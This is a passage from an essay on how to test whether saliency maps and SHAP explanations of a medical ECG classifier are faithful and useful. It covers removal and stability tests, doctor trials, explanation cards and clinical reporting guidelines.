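The last claim does not strictly depend on the others. The dummy map that followed the height of the signal did not use the network at all, but it would draw a cardiologist's eye to the QRS complex, which might help her reject a false label. A provider with a good trial of such a map could truthfully say that it improves decisions, but not that it shows what the network used. A hospital could not give the map to a patient as an explanation of how the software processed his data.

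### Testing the map itself

*FUTURE-AI* recommends that developers first measure the correctness of explanations by computation and only then study their effect on users. This order saves effort because a computer can rule out a useless explanation overnight, before developers run an expensive trial with cardiologists.

The easiest test is the weight-randomisation check, run on a few hundred recordings. If maps from the randomised network look much like the original ones, the method fails, unless the provider can show that the resemblance comes from something the randomised network still does. A related check is for what *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) calls label sensitivity, meaning that a method's map changes when someone requests it for a different label. If the classifier also detects atrial fibrillation, the provider can request a map for each label on the same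 recording. If the two maps are nearly identical, a cardiologist can't learn from them why the network chose one label over the other.

The provider should next run the removal test, with a random ranking for comparison. It should use the version of the network that it sells and recordings like those of its customers, and test each diagnosis separately with at least two ways of filling the gaps. The map fails if it does no better than the random ranking for even one diagnosis that the provider wants to explain, such as atrioventricular block, even if it does well for others, such as bundle branch block.

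An average alone is not enough to support claims about single patients. An average relative drop of 0.45 could mean that the score falls by about 0.45 for everyone, or by 0.85 for half of the patients and 0.05 for the other half. Wei and colleagues point out that skewness, one of their two summary statistics, can be zero both for a distribution with two peaks, like the second case, and for a symmetric distribution with one. They plot the whole distribution at ten levels of removal, from 5% to 95% of the points that counted towards the label, and the file should contain such a plot. They also advise checking the average first, because a method that fails on average is hardly worth examining further.

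A stability test uses changes that wouldn't matter to a cardiologist. The provider could start the recording 20 milliseconds later, add a little electrical noise within the machine's normal range, or use a second ECG taken a minute after the first. If the score stays at 0.83 but the colours move from the QRS complex to the T wave, the map isn't reliable enough to use at the bedside. Some methods give varying results even when the recording stays the same. SHAP estimates depend on random samples, so running the software twice can produce two different maps. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a radiologist who worried about this because a small area of an image can decide a diagnosis.

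An unstable map could still be faithful. Wei and colleagues warn that earlier stability tests assume the network behaves the same way on the original and the altered input, when it might have switched to other evidence and arrived at the same score. An engineer would want to know about that switch, but a cardiologist who sees only one of the two maps would be misled about how consistently the network relies on the same evidence.

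To test whether maps reveal shortcuts, the provider has to train networks with known ones. It could train one copy of the network on data in which every recording with bundle branch block carries a small calibration mark, and another on data in which those recordings carry a faint hum at mains frequency. It should confirm that each copy relies on its artefact by adding the artefact to healthy ECGs and checking that the label changes. Reviewers who know nothing about the artefacts then examine maps from these copies and from a clean network. The maps fail if the reviewers can't tell the networks apart, or if they report shortcuts in the clean one. Earlier experiments with blurred backgrounds suggest that the hum will be harder to identify from the maps. A good result applies only to the artefacts tested, so the maps could still miss other shortcuts.

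The provider should also recompute the maps with a second method, a second baseline and a different software package. Methods measure different things, so disagreement does not by itself prove a map wrong. It is more useful to check whether the statement the provider wants to print in its instructions holds across the maps. If "the network relied mainly on the QRS complex" is true with an average healthy beat as the baseline but false with a flat line, the provider can't print it without naming the baseline. Boggust and colleagues give an X-ray example in which black pixels can indicate a fracture. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would mark the fracture as unimportant. Their radiologist feared that a software vendor would get such a setting wrong.

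### Testing the people who use it

A map that passes all of these tests may still make doctors worse at catching errors. The provider therefore needs a trial with the people who will use the classifier, including junior doctors on night shifts if they will use it. One group sees only the label and score, the other also sees the map, and both see some wrong labels. The file should separately report the share of correct labels that doctors accept and the share of wrong labels that they reject.

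Such a trial has to be larger than most of those in the literature. If doctors reject 60% of wrong labels without the map and the provider hopes for 70% with it, each group has to judge about 360 wrong labels under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). The number is somewhat higher in practice because judgments by the same doctor tend to be similar. If each doctor judges 12 wrong labels, each group needs at least 30 doctors. If the classifier is wrong for 10% of patients and the trial keeps this rate, each doctor has to read 120 ECGs. Including more errors would reduce the reading but could make the doctors unusually suspicious.

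If doctors with the map are right more often overall but reject fewer wrong labels, a provider could fairly argue that patients benefit on balance. It could claim better accuracy, but it could not cite the map as a safeguard for human oversight.

Evidence also goes out of date. Retraining can change the maps even if accuracy stays the same, so the provider should repeat the computational tests with every update. *FUTURE-AI* recommends logging the software's predictions, the clinicians' decisions and any problems, and auditing periodically, for example once a year, for falling performance and changes in how users decide. For the ECG classifier, the hospital could store each score, map and doctor's decision, and later compare them with the confirmed diagnosis. If doctors accepted 40% of wrong labels in the first year and 55% in the second, they may have become complacent.

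The guideline also suggests that the people overseeing a system flag "implausible explanations". This makes sense as long as the provider investigates the network as well as the display, because tuning only the display until the complaints stopped could hide a real fault.

### Which thresholds come from research?

Research has established few thresholds for deciding when an explanation is reliable enough to use. It mostly provides baselines that a useful explanation map should outperform, and how large the margin should be is a matter of judgment.

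| Test | What research supplies | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No agreed limit | How much resemblance between old and new maps is too much |
| Removal | A random ranking as the minimum | The margin above it, and the share of patients for whom the map may fail |
| Stability | For SHAP, a limit below which the values carry some information | Which changes are harmless, and how far the colours may move |
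| Planted shortcuts | Guessing as the minimum | Which artefacts to plant, and how often reviewers must find them |
| Methods and baselines | No agreed limit | Which alternatives are reasonable |
| Doctors' decisions | The label alone as the comparison | How many extra accepted errors a gain in accuracy could justify |
| Monitoring | Yearly audits, as an example | When to withdraw the map |

The 5% tolerance for the sum of integrated gradients is the most exact figure available, but it only tests the accuracy of the calculation. Published scores from other networks don't work as pass marks either, because scores vary with the network, the data and the method used to fill the gaps.

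A provider should therefore write down its limits before it runs the tests and explain them in the file. If it chooses them afterwards, almost any map can pass. The limits should probably be stricter where the doctor has less other evidence. A map that fails for one patient in 20 may be tolerable for bundle branch block but harder to accept for a six-hour forecast in intensive care.

### Explanation cards

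An evidence file informs regulators and hospital buyers, but the doctor using the system will not read it. For the doctor, Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card. The provider works out how far a particular explanation holds and states beside it, in plain language, which conclusions the user may and may not draw. This makes the provider, rather than the user, responsible for avoiding a misreading.

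Their simpler example is a counterfactual for a loan. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account learns that she would have received the loan if she had had $14,000 in the account. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that turning 34 will not matter, but neither follows from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues made a card from German credit data with the advice to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice stays valid for any larger sum as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants might change the result. They prove that a counterfactual becomes informative, in the sense of their theorem on what users can conclude, once it comes with a region in which it stays valid.

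In the medical example, a doctor has a model that predicts heart disease, and the SHAP value for a 43-year-old patient's age is −0.22. She might assume that similar patients have similar values, and most patients of about 43 in the dataset do have values between −0.3 and −0.1. But with a different model, Günther and colleagues found a patient whose closest neighbours had both positive and negative values at nearly the same age.

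They call SHAP values locally stable if, for every patient *x* in a region around the patient *x*₀ and for every input *j*:

|Φⱼ(*x*) − Φⱼ(*x*₀)| ≤ εⱼ

Here Φⱼ is the SHAP value of input *j*, and εⱼ is the largest change in Φⱼ that the card allows. The SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the score, so within the region the score can differ from this patient's score, *f*(*x*₀), by at most ε₁ + … + ε_d, where *d* is the number of inputs. For scores between 0 and 1, the explanation is informative if that sum is smaller than either *f*(*x*₀) or 1 − *f*(*x*₀). This requirement is weak. With a score of 0.83, a sum of 0.50 meets it, but the doctor learns only that similar patients score at least 0.33.

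Even when SHAP values are stable, a doctor can infer the wrong direction of effect from them. In the plot, the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for the 43-year-old and zero for a 53-year-old, so the doctor may conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were ten years older. Günther and colleagues show a patient for whom this reasoning fails. The SHAP value for age rises with age among that patient's neighbours, but when they raised only the patient's age and ran the model again, the predicted risk fell.

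A feature's SHAP value can rise while the model's prediction falls, because each SHAP value may depend on all the inputs. For instance, chest pain during exercise might raise the predicted risk only at certain ages. If ten more years raise the SHAP value for age by 0.1 and lower the one for chest pain by 0.2, the prediction falls by 0.1, but the plot for age shows only the rise.

The problem does not arise in an additive model, where the SHAP value for age depends only on age and the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with age. But SHAP is least necessary there, since a doctor can read the model's curves directly.

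Other models may be nearly additive within a small region. To measure this, Günther and colleagues look at patients with the same age and ask how much their SHAP values for age still vary, which can only be due to other inputs. If the average leftover variance is at most ε for every input, there is an additive model *g* that approximates the original *f* in that region with:

average of [*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)]² ≤ *d*²ε

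The difference between *f* and *g* is a sum of *d* leftovers. Squaring the sum produces *d*² products, each at most ε on average, so the typical error is at most *d*√ε. With ten inputs and leftovers of about 0.01, this bound is 0.1. With 60 inputs it is 0.6, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. The bound allows for the worst case, in which none of the leftovers cancel out, so the real error may be much smaller. The provider can measure the real error by fitting *g* and comparing it with *f*.

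The finished card gives the patient's score and describes the region in which the statements hold, which in the example is men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 and cholesterol of 157 to 325. For each input, it shows the SHAP values of the 50 nearest neighbours and a fitted line. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the software varies that input for each patient in the region. The doctor may read the direction from the plot if the dotted lines lie close together, but if they lie far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot does not show how the prediction changes.

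### How much does a card add?

The card's clearest benefit is that it warns a doctor when a SHAP plot doesn't track the prediction, which she couldn't tell without it. But for a complex model, the warning may be all she gets. Günther and colleagues accept this and show two cards whose main content is that the plot is unusable. A hospital that had paid for explanations could get many cards like these.

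The example also has weaknesses. It treats a man of 29 and a man of 62 as similar patients, and few cardiologists would agree. The dotted lines come from reruns for about 50 people, so they don't guarantee anything about the next patient. The regions on the loan card are exact only because that model is a single decision tree, whose rules a program can read directly. No rule sets how far apart the dotted lines may be, and no user study has yet tested whether cards reduce misreadings.

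A sceptic could also question whether the doctor needs the SHAP values. The doctor asked what would happen if the patient were older, and the reruns behind the dotted lines show that directly.

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the AI Act. They say a card explains individual outputs in an accessible form and, by stating the limits of the explanation, helps the hospital better understand the system as a whole. The first claim is stronger, because a map with a card is easier to defend as a means of interpreting the output than a map alone, and the card makes it less likely that the provider has said something untrue about the map. But Article 13 also covers the limits of the system's performance, which are different from the limits of an explanation. A model could be wrong for a third of women even if the dotted lines on its card were narrow.

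### Carrying the card over to an ECG

Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tables of data such as age and cholesterol, so a provider of an ECG classifier would have to rework nearly every part of them.

A reliable explanation would first need inputs that a doctor can name. With 60,000 voltages as inputs and a leftover of 0.01 for each, the error bound is 600 for a score that can't exceed 1. Dividing each of the 12 ECG leads into five segments leaves 60 inputs, which is still too many for the bound to help, though the error might be acceptable if measured directly. Summing over the leads leaves five inputs but hides whether the network relied on one lead.

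Finding similar patients is also hard. The card for heart disease treats two patients as close if no single input differs much. By that measure, two otherwise identical ECGs are far apart if one starts ten milliseconds later, because the steep QRS complexes no longer line up. The provider could align the beats first, or compare patients by heart rate, QRS duration and similar measurements.

The software also has to vary one input while holding the rest fixed, but changing a single voltage produces a spike that no heart could generate, and changing lead II without lead III breaks the fixed relation between them. A more sensible program would widen the whole QRS complex in all the leads at once and leave the rest of the beat unchanged. A card could then include a statement like this invented example: "In 96 of 100 similar recordings, widening the QRS complex from 100 to 140 milliseconds raised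 the score." A cardiologist could use that statement, and because it describes the network's behaviour without colours, the provider might print it instead of the map.

For diagnoses that depend on rhythm, the program would have to move whole heartbeats, and the card would have to show which baseline was used and whether the explanation concerns moments or frequencies. All of this would have to fit on a screen that a doctor looks at for a few seconds.

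### Saliency cards

Boggust and colleagues had earlier proposed a different kind of card, which documents an attribution method in general and says nothing about a particular patient. They reviewed 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations, and derived ten attributes in three groups:

- Methodology covers whether the method gives the same map every time, how much it depends on settings such as the baseline, whether it needs access to the network's internals, how much computation it takes, and how easy it is to grasp what the numbers mean.
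- Sensitivity covers whether the map responds properly to changes in the input, the label and the model.
- Perceptibility covers whether the map avoids marking unnecessary features, and whether what people see in it matches the numbers.

The need seems real, since all eight experienced users interviewed had chosen methods partly because they were popular. With the cards, users could compare methods on the attributes they cared about and choose one within a few minutes.

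Boggust and colleagues argue that no method suits everyone and that faithfulness is too broad a goal to test as a single property. Their interviews partly support this. A computational biologist wanted maps with few marks because colleagues had to interpret long sequences, while a developer of attribution methods wanted to see every relevant feature so as not to miss a shortcut. But some attributes are hard to treat as preferences in a hospital. For example, a map that ignores the network's weights can't explain its output to anyone. The radiologist, the only clinician among the nine interviewees, discussed only five of the ten attributes, not including the three kinds of sensitivity, so the interviews show little about how doctors would rank them.

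For the ECG classifier, a saliency card could help an engineer choose between integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, but the engineer would still need to run tests on the product because the best method depends on the network.

### Reporting guidelines and standards

Medical journals already have checklists for AI research, but these do little to make researchers test explanations. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model, including data sources and performance in important subgroups. No item concerns evidence about explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who had called explanations of single decisions a false hope, co-wrote the statement, but their view may be unrelated to the omission.

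For medical imaging, researchers can use the checklist that Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. One item covers methods of explainability, such as saliency maps, and in one published copy it also covers how researchers validated them. This is close to the evidence needed to judge whether an explanation is reliable, but studies in at least one field rarely report it. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of software that detects inflammation around dental implants, found that studies met 73.3% of the checklist's items on average, though only one study reported explainability methods.

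Full compliance with the checklist would not make a map reliable, because a paper could satisfy every item by fully describing a failed removal test. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide, also separates the reporting of evidence from the rigour of the study behind it.

*FUTURE-AI* comes closer to demanding evidence, because it covers what developers should do as well as what they should report. It rates each recommendation as "recommended" or "highly recommended". Defining the need for explanations is highly recommended, and so are logging and periodic audits for tools that are ready for clinical use. Evaluating the explanations is only recommended, even for those tools. A developer could therefore follow every highly recommended item and still release an untested attribution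 map.

The European transparency standard now in preparation could require providers to test their explanations. A useful minimum would be a removal test on the product itself, with results reported for each diagnosis. The test would remove the data the explanation ranks as most important and check whether the model's output changes more than when data are removed at random. The standard would also have to specify what values replace the removed data, since a provider could otherwise try several replacements and report the one that made its explanation look best.
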